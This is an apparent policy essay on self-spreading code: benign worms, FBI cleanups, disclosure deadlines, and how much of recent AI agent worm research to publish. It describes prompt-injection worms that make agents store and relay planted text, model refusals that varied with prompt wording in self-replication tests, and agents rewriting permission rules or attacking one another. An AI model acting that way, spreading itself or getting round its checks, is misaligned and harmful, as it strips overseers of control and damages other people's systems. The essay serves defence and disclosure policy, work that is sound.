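Hajime appeared in October 2016 and infected the same kinds of devices as Mirai. It blocked several of the routes that Mirai and its relatives used, and displayed a message from an author claiming to be a "white hat", a well-meaning hacker. In April 2017 the security company Kaspersky counted almost 300,000 infected devices. Researchers found no attack function, but the author could have sent one to every copy at any time. The protection also lasted only until a device was restarted. Restarting cleared Hajime from memory but left the old password in place, so another worm could then infect the device.

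BrickerBot, which the security company Radware reported in 2017, permanently disabled insecure devices so that nobody could use them in an attack. Owners lost working cameras, and only other people benefited. BrickerBot probably wasn't strictly a worm, since a device it had disabled couldn't pass it on. Its anonymous author called the project "Internet Chemotherapy" and claimed to have destroyed more than ten million devices, a figure nobody has confirmed. The author also claimed some responsibility for an outage at a small Californian internet provider in April 2017. The author retired that December and published part of the code, and researchers warned that criminals could reuse the attacks in it.

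None of the three produced good evidence that it made the internet safer. Wifatch and Hajime probably kept some devices out of botnets for a while. But Mirai's attacks on Dyn came a year after Wifatch became public, so any benefit was limited.

### Clean-ups under a warrant

Governments have cleaned up infected machines without asking their owners, but they did not use self-spreading code to do it. In January 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI had removed a version of PlugX, spying software it attributed to hackers working for China, from about 4,200 computers in the United States. That version spread on USB drives. The French security company Sekoia had gained control of the server that sent commands to infected computers, and had found that PlugX had a self-delete command.

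The FBI tested the command to make sure it did not affect anything else on a computer, and obtained a series of warrants from a federal court. It then sent the command to infected computers in the United States and notified the owners through their internet providers. The computers were already contacting the server, so the FBI did not have to search for machines or break into new ones. The command did not copy itself, and investigators could track where it went.

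In an earlier, similarly narrow operation in 2021, the FBI removed backdoors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers under a court order, but left the servers unpatched. Such limited operations often leave the job incomplete. Deleting PlugX from a computer, for example, doesn't clean an infected USB drive that isn't plugged in. But the narrow scope limits what can go wrong, and if something does, there is a court record and an agency to complain to.

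The warrants took the place of the owners' consent, but the FBI still had to test the command to establish that it was safe.

### What agreement would solve

Bontchev's objections mix two concerns in the same way. Some are about doing things to people's machines without permission, and others are about mistakes, which can happen even when the owner has agreed to take part. The table lists his twelve objections under the assumption that every owner has agreed in advance.

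| Objection | If every owner agrees |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised changes | Disappears |
| Loss of trust in one's own machine | Mostly disappears |
| The bad name of viruses | Mostly disappears among those taking part |
| Confusion with malicious programs | Shrinks, because owners can expect the program |
| Use of resources | Normal use is acceptable; runaway copying is not |
| Loss of technical support | Remains, but owners can accept the risk knowingly |
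| Incompatibility with other software | Remains, though owners can test first |
| No control over where it spreads | Remains, because a copy may reach someone who did not agree |
| Bugs that the author can't recall | Remains |
| Misuse by attackers | Remains |
| An excuse for malicious authors | Remains |
| An ordinary program would do | Becomes stronger |

The Xerox worm is the best evidence that a self-spreading program can go wrong even with permission. Xerox had permitted it, and it still crashed about 100 computers. Weaver and Ellis point out that a worm restricted to a company's private addresses could also spread outside the company, because many organisations use the same private addresses. If a laptop carries a copy to another organisation's office, the copy may find addresses there that match the permitted ones.

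The last row is the strongest objection to benign worms. Releasing a worm without every owner's consent is a crime in most countries, and owners who all consent can install an ordinary updater instead. Anyone releasing a benign worm therefore needs a job that every owner agrees to and that ordinary distribution can't do. Patching very rarely meets both conditions, though Ray's experiment does.

### Defensive agents as white blood cells

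AI agents have revived the idea that a self-spreading program could be beneficial. In issue 467 of the newsletter *Import AI* (August 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the Toronto worm and then predicted an internet full of attacking and defending agents. He wrote that people may need to release their own agents "to serve as kinds of white blood cells". He made this suggestion in a single sentence, which leaves open whether the agents would copy themselves or enter machines uninvited.

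In 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems. It aimed to develop software agents that would enter networks infected by botnets, including those whose owners did not know of the infection, and disable the malware with few side effects. In 2005 a group of researchers proposed an "immune system" in which decoy computers would detect a virus and spread the cure. Schneier criticised that scheme in an earlier post, also called *Benevolent Worms*, for assuming that the fix works properly.

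The figures quoted from the 2005 proposal are less impressive than they look. With decoys making up 0.4% of the network, the virus would infect 5% of 50,000 computers but only 0.001% of 200 million. The number of infected computers hardly changes, from 2,500 in the small network to 2,000 in the large one, while the number of decoys that somebody would have to run rises from 200 to 800,000.

AI weakens some of the old objections. A conventional counter-worm applies the same fix everywhere, whereas an agent could examine a machine first and leave it alone if it runs hospital equipment. Defenders would also have a better chance of containing a slow AI worm. If a response takes a day, a worm that doubles every three days grows by only about 26% in that time, while Slammer would have finished spreading within minutes. But the extra time would also help defenders who rely on ordinary patches and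 warnings.

The risk of error is probably greater with autonomous agents. The Toronto worm rewrote its own code when it got stuck, and a defensive agent might likewise rewrite a rule requiring it to ask permission. Defensive agents could also attack one another, as Claude agents did when Anthropic tested them with conflicting tasks. Those agents had not been told to hunt for intruders, so agents built for that purpose by companies that don't share information would probably be more likely to make the same mistake.

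White blood cells also work inside one body, for that body's benefit. The closest equivalent is an agent that a company runs on its own network, with permission to act there and someone who can switch it off. Few of the objections to benign worms apply to this version of Clark's idea, and a company can try it without releasing anything onto other people's machines.

### What a claim of good purpose has to show

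Whatever an author intends, other people can delete the useful part of published code and keep the part that spreads, as Bontchev warned about Cohen's maintenance virus. A reviewer should therefore judge the program as if its useful function and its permission checks were gone. If an effective worm would remain, the program's purpose should count very little in favour of publication.

The author should also be able to explain why the program has to copy itself, preferably by comparing it with an ordinary updater on the same machines. Patching computers is not a sufficient reason, because updaters already do that. For devices that nobody manages, the author would need to show that the repair lasts and doesn't leave owners with broken equipment. Wifatch, Hajime and BrickerBot each failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

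The author should also show who gave permission, how the program checks for it, and what the program does when it gets no answer. The safe default is Bontchev's, which treats no answer as a refusal. The author should report trials on consenting owners' machines, including any machines that the program damaged or reached by mistake, and how long it took to stop every copy. The program needs a working stop command even if it has an end date, as Welchia did.

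Even a program that passes all of this may not need a public release. The benefit goes to owners who have agreed to run it, and they can get it privately. A few reviewers can also inspect the source without it being published. Publication is most useful when the code is already on strangers' machines, as Wifatch was, because the owners need to know what it did there. That reason doesn't apply to a program that has never left the laboratory.

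## Whom to tell before publishing, and how long to wait

Anyone planning to publish about self-propagating code can reduce the harm by first telling people who could prepare for it. The standard procedure in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells those who can fix it, then publishes once it is fixed or an agreed period has passed. This works fairly well when a worm depends on one product, but badly when it can use any of thousands of ordinary weaknesses, because no single company can fix the problem.

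### From report to publication

Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker, usually through a security address or reporting page. The maker acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and works on a fix. They agree on a date, the maker releases the fix, and the finder publishes an account of the flaw. Most flaws also get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue, so that everyone knows which flaw an announcement refers to.

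A coordinator can step in when the maker doesn't reply or when the flaw affects many makers' products. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. As CERT/CC explains in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, it plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, unless it negotiates another date with the finder. If the maker answers, CERT/CC helps to test the patch and to notify downstream vendors, whose own products include the affected software. If the maker doesn't answer, CERT/CC tries to alert the downstream vendors, sends the maker a reminder and publishes anyway.

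### How finders came to set deadlines

People who detected the Morris worm did not know whom to tell, and within weeks DARPA set up CERT/CC. For its first twelve years, the centre had no automatic deadline for making a flaw public. Many researchers complained that software companies took advantage of this by leaving reports unanswered for months. Some turned to full disclosure, which meant publishing everything at once on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, often with working attack code.

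In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. This deadline, the oldest still in use, never applied to attack code. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC still refused to publish exploits, the programs that show how to use a flaw.

Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, attacked full disclosure a year later in an essay called *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Code Red, Nimda and other worms had done great damage in 2001, and he blamed researchers who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws, though he did not object to announcing that a flaw existed. He argued that administrators don't need to know how a flaw works to install a patch, just as people don't need to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin. He also pointed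 out that patches had existed well before the worms, so published exploits had not persuaded people to install them.

Critics replied that Microsoft had an obvious interest in limiting publicity about its own mistakes. Bruce Schneier wrote the next month that before researchers began publishing, companies had ignored reports, dismissed flaws as theoretical and put off fixing them. He believed the threat of publication made them act.

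The Slammer episode supports part of each argument. Litchfield's published code persuaded few owners to patch, as Culp would have predicted. But Microsoft had produced the patch within about two months of Litchfield's report, when every software company knew that researchers might publish. That fits Schneier's account, though one case can't prove it. Deadlines were a reasonable compromise because they gave companies a limited time to act. But they work by putting pressure on whoever can fix the flaw, so they do much less when nobody can fix it.

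The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers how companies should receive reports of flaws and issue advisories. It doesn't specify a number of days to wait, so finders and coordinators choose their own. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days. Google (2015) applied the same period to the rest of the company and argued that attackers invest far more than defenders in finding flaws, so a flaw in a prominent product "is often already known by advanced and stealthy actors".

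Project Zero has changed the details several times. In 2020 it began to wait the full 90 days even when a fix came early, partly to catch incomplete fixes before publication, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. From 2021 it waited 30 days after a timely fix to give people time to install it. In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would name the company, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw.

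### Shorter deadlines in late 2026

A 90-day wait assumes that nobody else will find the same flaw in the meantime and that attackers need time to work out an attack from a patch. AI has undermined both assumptions. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. She treats the time between a patch and an attack as roughly zero. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports that different finders are discovering the same flaws more often. Both organisations announced shorter waits in November 2026.

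| Publisher | Wait in December 2026 | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | – |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | For reports made from 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |

The longer the wait before publication, the more likely a hostile group is to find the flaw independently. If the group has a 1% chance of finding it each week, its chance over 13 weeks, or about 90 days, is 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%. If AI raises the weekly chance to 5%, the 13-week chance rises to 49%, and cutting the wait to four weeks would lower it to 19%. These weekly chances are invented, and neither Silvanovich nor Anthropic gives a measured rate.

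The calculation also shows that a shorter deadline helps only if the fix arrives sooner or the warning lets people protect themselves, because it doesn't slow attackers down. Companies told Project Zero that an immediate cut would expose users while company processes were still being improved, and that some companies might give up on a deadline they had no hope of meeting. The team is therefore shortening the deadline in stages.

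Project Zero's new rule is also less strict than the old one for flaws that companies fix quickly. Under the old rule, if a company fixed a flaw on day 10, the details came out on day 40. Now they normally come out on day 90, unless the company asks for earlier publication. The difference will disappear when the 30-day rule starts.

The two organisations disagree about whether to withhold technical details after a patch. Silvanovich argues that doing so gives users a false sense of secrecy, because attackers can get the details from the patch almost at once. Anthropic will normally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Silvanovich's argument is convincing when attackers have good tools and the skill to use them, but the extra wait may still delay less capable people, who often gain the most from a release.

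Shorter deadlines will also strain the people who write the fixes. Anthropic admits that it has not published some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago, despite passing its own deadline, and it is giving those projects another 30 days. It has promised to agree on a manageable pace before sending any one project a large number of reports. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Emily Fox (2026) of the software company Red Hat objects that the speed of AI can't replace a process built on people and trust. OpenAI's plan for handling flaws found by AI lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026).

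For worms, the critical period starts when the details of a flaw become public. Guan and colleagues found that the Toronto worm could exploit newly published flaws within hours. A disclosure that starts the repair work for one product may therefore also give an already running worm a new way to break into systems.

### Reporting a worm to the people who can stop it

Coordinated disclosure fits best when the worm depends on how a particular framework works. OpenClaw agents read messages from shared chats and can install add-ons from a public marketplace. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed that text arriving through these channels could make an agent store it, act on it and pass it to other agents. The whole cycle succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials on a private network. The team reported the problem to OpenClaw's maintainers before submitting the paper, and promised to agree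 with them on what to release once the maintainers had dealt with it.

The maintainers could act on the report by turning on OpenClaw's sandbox by default, which would protect most new users. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox stopped the worm in every test, but users had to turn on OpenClaw's sandbox themselves, and none of the 82 public configuration files that the team analysed enabled it. The change would make OpenClaw somewhat less convenient, and users already find its security controls a burden. One operator gave up on the command approval system because it took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

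A hurried fix could easily stop a worm's harmful actions without stopping its spread. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the commands an agent could run, they blocked the harmful actions in their tests, but the worm kept spreading at nearly the same rate through agents that showed no symptoms. A maintainer who tested only for damage would think the problem was solved, so the finder has good reason to test a proposed fix before publication. Project Zero has stopped making publication depend on whether a fix works, because arguing about it with companies took too much time. That is sensible for a team with several new flaws a week, but a team with one worm has time to check.

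AgentWorm's disclosure had gaps. The team also got an adapted version to work on Hermes Agent, a framework with separate developers, in 57% of trials, but the paper's ethics statement mentions a report only to OpenClaw. The statement also sets no date for ending the wait if OpenClaw's maintainers do nothing. According to the introduction, a minimal implementation is already online, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to decide how much to release after the repairs.

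Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, handled disclosure to several affected projects more carefully. Their worm crossed between agent frameworks made by different developers, and they notified the maintainers of all three frameworks they tested before posting the paper in May 2026. They call the frameworks A, B and C, and are withholding the names until the maintainers have defences ready or an agreed date arrives. The agreed date keeps one slow project from delaying publication indefinitely.

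If the names are hidden, people who run Framework B can't take precautions, because they don't know that it is the product they use. Project Zero's 2025 trial instead named the product and hid the flaw. Which is better depends on what else is public. Zha and Wang had described the general type of attack in some detail, so an attacker who learned the name could have known where to use it. Announcing only that a product has an unspecified flaw helps an attacker much less, and users know to watch for an update.

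Another difficulty with open-source frameworks is that a fix to the main version doesn't automatically reach forks, and OpenClaw has tens of thousands of them. CERT/CC can privately warn a handful of downstream vendors, but a message to the owners of all those forks would amount to publication. The realistic course is to tell the maintainers of the few widely used forks in advance and the rest on the day the fix is released.

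### When there is no product to fix

The Toronto worm had no equivalent of OpenClaw's maintainers, who could act on an advance warning. It mostly used flaws that software makers had already announced, along with reused passwords and careless settings. Telling the makers would have achieved little because thousands of system owners still had to act. The developer of the worm's open-weight model could not recall the model or cut off access to it.

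Guan and colleagues instead notified what they call the appropriate national science, security and defence bodies before publishing, and asked Canadian authorities how to disclose the research without helping attackers. According to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks*, the authorities helped make sure the paper contained nothing useful to an attacker. The team then changed the paper considerably.

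Consulting an outside reader was sensible, because authors are poor judges of which details of their work a stranger would find useful. But the team has not named the agencies or said how long it waited, so other researchers can't copy the arrangement. Its public account also mentions only Canadian bodies, although a worm of this kind would cross borders as easily as WannaCry did.

Early notice could have helped even without a patch. A national agency could have privately told hospitals and power companies which network traces to look for. The researchers built their test network without internal barriers, and they believe even basic divisions between groups of machines would have substantially limited the worm's reach. Agencies can recommend such divisions at any time without revealing how the worm works.

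### Weaknesses in the mathematics

A case from December 2026 shows how companies and governments handle a finding that has no quick fix. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) did not name the affected systems, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto). It urged operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

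In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

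They could announce the remedy without revealing the flaw because the remedy already existed. The new standards rely on different mathematics, and an engineer can install them without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Culp's point about the aspirin applies here and to most defences against agent worms.

But the secrecy makes the warning hard to judge. Outsiders can't tell whether an attacker would need a week or a decade to exploit the flaws, so they have to rely on the companies and agencies when deciding how much to spend. Two companies also made the finding within a few months of each other, which is good evidence that a third group could too, and a reason to treat the time gained as short.

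The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser had replied to the government's announcement. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when people need time to prepare. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because mathematical discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her on this point. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

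Her distinction is useful for worm research, but worm researchers have to be cautious about their experiments as well as about publication, because a worm can escape while its author is still studying it. Caution about publication is enough for most mathematics, since a proof that breaks a code does nothing until somebody uses it.

How long to wait before publishing should depend on who would be hurt, as Anthropic's practice illustrates. In July 2026 it published attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that neither finding affected any system in use. When the affected systems were in use, in December, the company published almost nothing. A worm that works only on a purpose-built test network is closer to the July case than one that works on ordinary company networks.

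### Who can act on a warning

The people worth telling in advance are those who can do something before publication that they could not do as well afterwards.

| Recipient | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Framework maintainers | Fix flaws, change unsafe defaults, warn users | Update independent forks or machines whose owners ignore updates |
| Model developers | Block accounts, watch for similar requests, test the next model against the method | Recall open weights |
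| National response teams | Contact many organisations privately, share signs of infection, bring in other countries | Make every owner act |
| Cloud providers | Look for copies on rented machines and suspend the accounts | See or stop copies on hardware they don't run |
| Code hosts | Prepare to recognise and remove copies of the code | Recall copies that people have downloaded |

The best order depends on how the worm spreads. If it rents servers and sends requests to a commercial model, the cloud provider and the model developer should hear first, because they can probably stop most copies. If it passes text between agents, the framework's maintainers are the most important people to tell. The national team is the natural first contact for a worm like Toronto's, or for an author who can't work out whom else to tell.

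American authors can report through VINCE-NT, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA has hosted since 17 September 2026. It replaces a platform that CERT/CC ran (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). The US government also has a flaw coordination programme called Gold Eagle. Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government had promised too much, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Both deal with flaws in products, so an author with a general-purpose worm may have to explain why the report names no product.

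Some government agencies that protect networks also break into them, and may prefer to keep a technique for themselves. WannaCry spread with an exploit that the NSA had reportedly developed and then lost. An author can reduce this risk by telling a civilian response team and at least one party outside government at the same time.

Every extra recipient could also leak the finding. Most of the recipients in the table don't need the code. A cloud provider can look for copies if it knows how they behave on a rented server, and a national team can write a warning from a good description. Framework maintainers may need a working demonstration to test a fix, but the demonstration can stop after one harmless step.

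### Ending the wait when no patch will come

Researchers who find an ordinary flaw wait to publish until there is a patch or a deadline passes. For a general-purpose worm there may never be a patch, and an author who waits until every network is safe will never publish. Publishing everything on day 90 also makes little sense, because the deadline is meant to pressure a company and no company is responsible for fixing the problem.

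It would be better to set separate conditions for the warning and the code. The warning should have a firm date, and CERT/CC's 45 days is a reasonable upper limit. That is enough time for a maintainer to change a default, a cloud provider to write a detection rule and a national team to brief hospitals. It is far too short for thousands of organisations to rebuild their networks, but they are unlikely to start until somebody warns them. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows different timing for especially serious threats and for problems that require a change to an established standard. A recipient who asks for more time should therefore have to name the remaining work and give a new date.

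Some events should bring the warning forward. CERT/CC's guide to disclosure timing gives as reasons evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, and a vendor that doesn't respond, acts in bad faith or denies the problem. Anthropic allows only seven days when an attack is under way. A worm's author should also warn people within hours if a copy escapes the test network, and earlier than planned if another group announces similar work. If someone else has already described the method, staying silent mostly keeps defenders from hearing a second opinion.

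None of these events makes it safe to release working code. An attack in progress is a good reason to tell everyone what to look for, but releasing the code would give more people the means to attack. Waiting doesn't necessarily make release safe either, since an unpatched network may be just as easy to enter in a year. The author should agree with the recipients on what would have to change before the code is released. For AgentWorm, that could be a safer default that has reached most users. For the Toronto worm, it might be evidence that ordinary public frameworks can already do the same thing.

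## How much to publish: full code, redacted papers and vetted access

Once the warnings have gone out, the author has to decide how much of the work to make public. There are several options between releasing all the code and publishing nothing. Redacted publication means publishing the results but leaving out details that would help someone rebuild the system. Vetted access means giving the code only to applicants after checking their identity and purpose. Staged release means starting with a weaker version or a small audience, and widening the release if nothing goes wrong.

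### Six release decisions

Two teams faced this choice in early 2024. In February, Benjamin Zimmerman and a colleague announced "Synthetic Cancer", a prototype worm that used a language model to rewrite its own code and write the emails that carried it to new victims. The colleague wrote in *Comments on the "Synthetic Cancer" Paper* (2024) that they had published only the non-technical part of their paper and no source code. In March, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi announced Morris II, the self-copying prompt that spread between email assistants, and put the code for their experiments online.

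Four more teams made the same decision in 2026.

| Project | Made public | Held back | Plan for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Cancer | Non-technical account | Technical account, source code | None announced |
| Morris II | Paper, experimental code | – | – |
| AgentWorm (Zhang and colleagues) | Framework's name, stages of the attack, results, a minimal implementation | Key parts of the attack text | More material, with the scope to be agreed with OpenClaw |
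| Palisade (Air and colleagues) | Paper, test set-up, prompts, scripts, run logs | – | – |
| Cross-platform worm (Zha and Wang) | Type of attack, overall results, a defence with its proof | Framework names, attack text, scripts | Release after fixes or on an agreed date |
| Toronto worm (Guan and colleagues) | Results, outline of the design, containment methods | Code, the agent's tools and reasoning structure, the model's name | Vetted access to the code; a public test environment |

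Palisade released the most, possibly because an attacker who downloaded everything would have gained fairly little. The paper doesn't give this reason where it announces the release, but other parts suggest it. Anyone could already download the Qwen models and the coding tools that ran them, and Air and colleagues had not adapted either for copying. They mostly added deliberately weak servers and the instructions for attacking them.

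The prompts are the weakest part of that case. The largest Qwen model refused 62% of the first-hop runs, and whether a model refused depended partly on how the researchers described the task. They tested 22 versions of the prompt, so publishing the full texts saves an attacker some trial and error. One plainly worded prompt and a description of the others would have let readers judge most of the experiment. Critics of the project have focused on how easy its targets were, not on the release.

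The main thing Guan and colleagues in Toronto withheld was the new framework they had built. They argue that a good framework is what makes a small model effective against a network. For each detail, they considered how much leaving it out would hinder other researchers trying to understand the threat. They still published a map of the worm's spread in every run, and they promise to release the test environment when the paper is formally published.

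The seemingly opposite Palisade and Toronto decisions both roughly fit the rule of publishing what people already have and holding back what is new. Morris II fits it less well, because the idea was new and the code was public. The harm was probably small, since the worm attacked simplified email assistants in what Zhang and colleagues call "toy sandboxes". By the time the Morris II paper appeared at a security conference in 2025, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi had changed its subtitle from "Unleashing" worms to "Preventing" their spread.

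"Synthetic Cancer" predicts that the threat will need a few months to mature, and was published to warn people about it. The paper describes its choice of how much to publish as a middle ground. Most of the protections it recommends are familiar, such as requiring signatures on programs, scanning email attachments and training staff, and a company could adopt all of these after reading the non-technical account. Its claim that the prototype is not dangerous because it does not encrypt files or extort anyone is less convincing. A worm is dangerous because it spreads, and the paper concedes that someone else could add encryption or extortion.

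Zhang and colleagues withheld details that would "materially lower the barrier to exploitation". They argue that OpenClaw's code is public, so determined attackers could find its weaknesses anyway, and keeping quiet about them would leave defenders uninformed. That is a good reason to publish the weaknesses, but it doesn't show that the redaction works. The paper still names the framework and describes the attack stage by stage. The team did not test how much the exact wording matters, so nobody can say how much protection comes from withholding the text.

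The minimal implementation that undercuts the researchers' promise is on a site that hides authors' names from peer reviewers, so they may have meant it for reviewers. But the public paper includes the link. They could have avoided the problem by sending reviewers the code privately.

Zha and Wang promised to release their "artifacts" after the three frameworks were fixed. Waiting for fixes makes sense for the frameworks' names and for examples that work only on them, but less sense for the general tools they built. One tool searches any framework's source code for places where planted text could reach the model, and another improves the text that the worm spreads. Both would still be useful against other frameworks after these three were fixed. It is unclear whether "artifacts" includes these tools, and they need a separate decision.

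### What outsiders can check in a redacted paper

Readers can check a lot without the code. For example, anyone can use the published counts to find the error in the Toronto paper's 73.8% figure.

Security specialists could also judge how realistic the test was without access to the code. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Fortune (Goldman, 2026) that real companies have monitoring and authentication barriers that could change the outcome dramatically. He also pointed out that a worm carrying its own model has to move very large files, which defenders could look for.

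Other researchers can build on a redacted result too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Toronto findings to identify defences that would still block the worm's routes, such as dividing up networks and cancelling stolen passwords. It reasonably treats the experiment as better evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can hide. But it has to repeat the Toronto figures without being able to confirm them.

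Guan and colleagues' most important claim is that their framework supplies technical facts that a small model lacks. Outsiders can't check this claim, or tell how general the facts are, because the team withheld the relevant part. The worm should cope with an unfamiliar network if the facts are general, but if they closely matched the weaknesses the team had planted, its success would partly reflect how well the team had prepared it for its own test. The worm also exploited three newly published vulnerabilities, which is evidence that it can generalise, but three is a small number.

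One or two outside researchers could settle it by building their own set of test machines and running the worm on them in a contained laboratory. This is probably the best use of vetted access. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the withheld code with the paper can make the check more convincing. A fingerprint is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A reviewer who sees the code a year later can then confirm that it is the version behind the published results.

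Readers lost more useful information to redaction in the cross-platform paper. Zha and Wang found that agents obeyed planted text more often when it reached the model as part of a user's request than when it arrived in the background instructions. They report the two rates only as "High" and "Lower", and leave the detailed measurements to a later version. Readers cannot judge the size of the effect from those words, and overall percentages seem unlikely to have helped an attacker.

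Their defence is much easier to check because they printed the proof. They divide an attack into three steps: an agent stores text from an attacker, a model later reads it, and the agent then does something risky, such as changing its own settings. One rule stops an agent with risky powers from reading stored text that may have come from an attacker. Another removes those powers after the agent reads untrusted text from outside. If the software enforces both rules completely and labels stored text accurately, an attack can't complete all three steps. A reader can follow that argument without seeing a worm's code, but only tests on a real framework could show whether the framework meets those conditions.

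### How long withholding lasts

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gives a rough idea of how long it takes others to reproduce a withheld model. In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Two Brown University students published their own full-sized version in August, so withholding the model delayed public access to a similar one by about six months.

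In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Either the danger was small or misuse was hard to detect. The staged release at least gave people time to look for misuse, and the early versions were too weak to do much damage even if the company had misjudged them.

Publishing a weak version of self-copying code for everyone first can still be dangerous, because even a crude worm can get out of control, as Morris's did. It would be safer to share the code with a few reviewers first and widen access in stages.

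No one has measured how long it takes to rebuild an agent worm from a redacted paper. Nobody seems to have published a reconstruction of the Toronto worm, but a criminal who built one would have no reason to announce it. Separate teams have, however, reached similar results at about the same time. The first version of the AgentWorm paper appeared in March 2026. Two months later, Zha and Wang announced their cross-platform worm and described AgentWorm as concurrent and independent work. The Palisade and Toronto papers came out less than four weeks apart.

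Better models will probably shorten the delay. In Palisade's tests, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters took full control of the target in 36% of the runs it didn't refuse, but never produced a working copy. Its successor, the same size and run in the same software, took control in 81% and produced a working copy in 13%. If the Toronto framework mainly makes up for what small models don't know, each new generation of models will need it less. If small models improve as quickly as Zhou and Freeman expect, keeping the framework secret could lose much of its value within months.

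A few months can still be useful if defenders use them. Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman that most security professionals already know what to do but don't have the money. Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the security company RunSybil, thought the harder problem was knowing which of a company's many weaknesses would let an attacker take control. More secrecy alone would do little about either problem. An author who withholds code to give defenders time should be able to say who is using that time and for what.

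### Who gets access, and in what form

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the most prominent recent example of vetted access. The Next Web (2026) reported that the model could write working attack code quickly and cheaply enough to help groups that had lacked the resources to mount such attacks. According to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), Anthropic gave access in April 2026 to about 40 organisations that maintain critical computer infrastructure, so that they could patch weaknesses before attackers found them. In early June it announced access for 150 more. OpenAI shared a similar system with hundreds of organisations and expanded access to thousands of partners within weeks.

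David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who reviewed the worm paper but did not help build the worm, told the newspaper that broader distribution was the right approach. The case for that is strong with a model like Mythos Preview, because each new user can find and repair weaknesses in its own software. It is much weaker with the Toronto worm. Only people testing detectors or checking the results would need the code, so the access list for a worm should be far shorter.

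Anthropic can also enforce safeguards after it releases a model, because it controls access to the model. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A worm's author doesn't have this option, because anyone with a copy of an agent framework can delete any safeguard it contains.

Control also matters after a leak. Anthropic can close a customer's Mythos account if an outsider gets into it, but nobody can take back a worm's code once an outsider has a copy.

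Copies given only to vetted recipients sometimes leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the files on the forum 4chan. For years, criminals have also used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks, even though its maker vets its customers.

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of holders. If each holder independently has a 1% chance per year of leaking the code, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 3% for three holders, 33% for 40 and 85% for 190. The 1% is invented, and a careful laboratory may do much better, but one badly chosen recipient can matter more than the average leak rate.

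Authors can avoid most of this risk by inviting approved researchers to use the code in the authors' contained laboratory. The visitors could bring their own test machines and take away measurements, but not the worm. This takes staff time, and the visitors have to trust the hosts' equipment. It therefore wouldn't suit every study, but it would suit the most needed check of the Toronto result.

Guan and colleagues have left the vetting to their university, which was still working out the process in June. Applicants will need a defensive research purpose and will have to agree to terms on how they use the code. A university is better placed than a lone author to check credentials and enforce an agreement. But it also has a research reputation to protect, and it may approve friendly applicants more readily than critics. Someone like O'Reilly, who questions how well the result would carry over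 to real companies, might be the most useful person to approve. At least one person from outside the university should take part in each decision.

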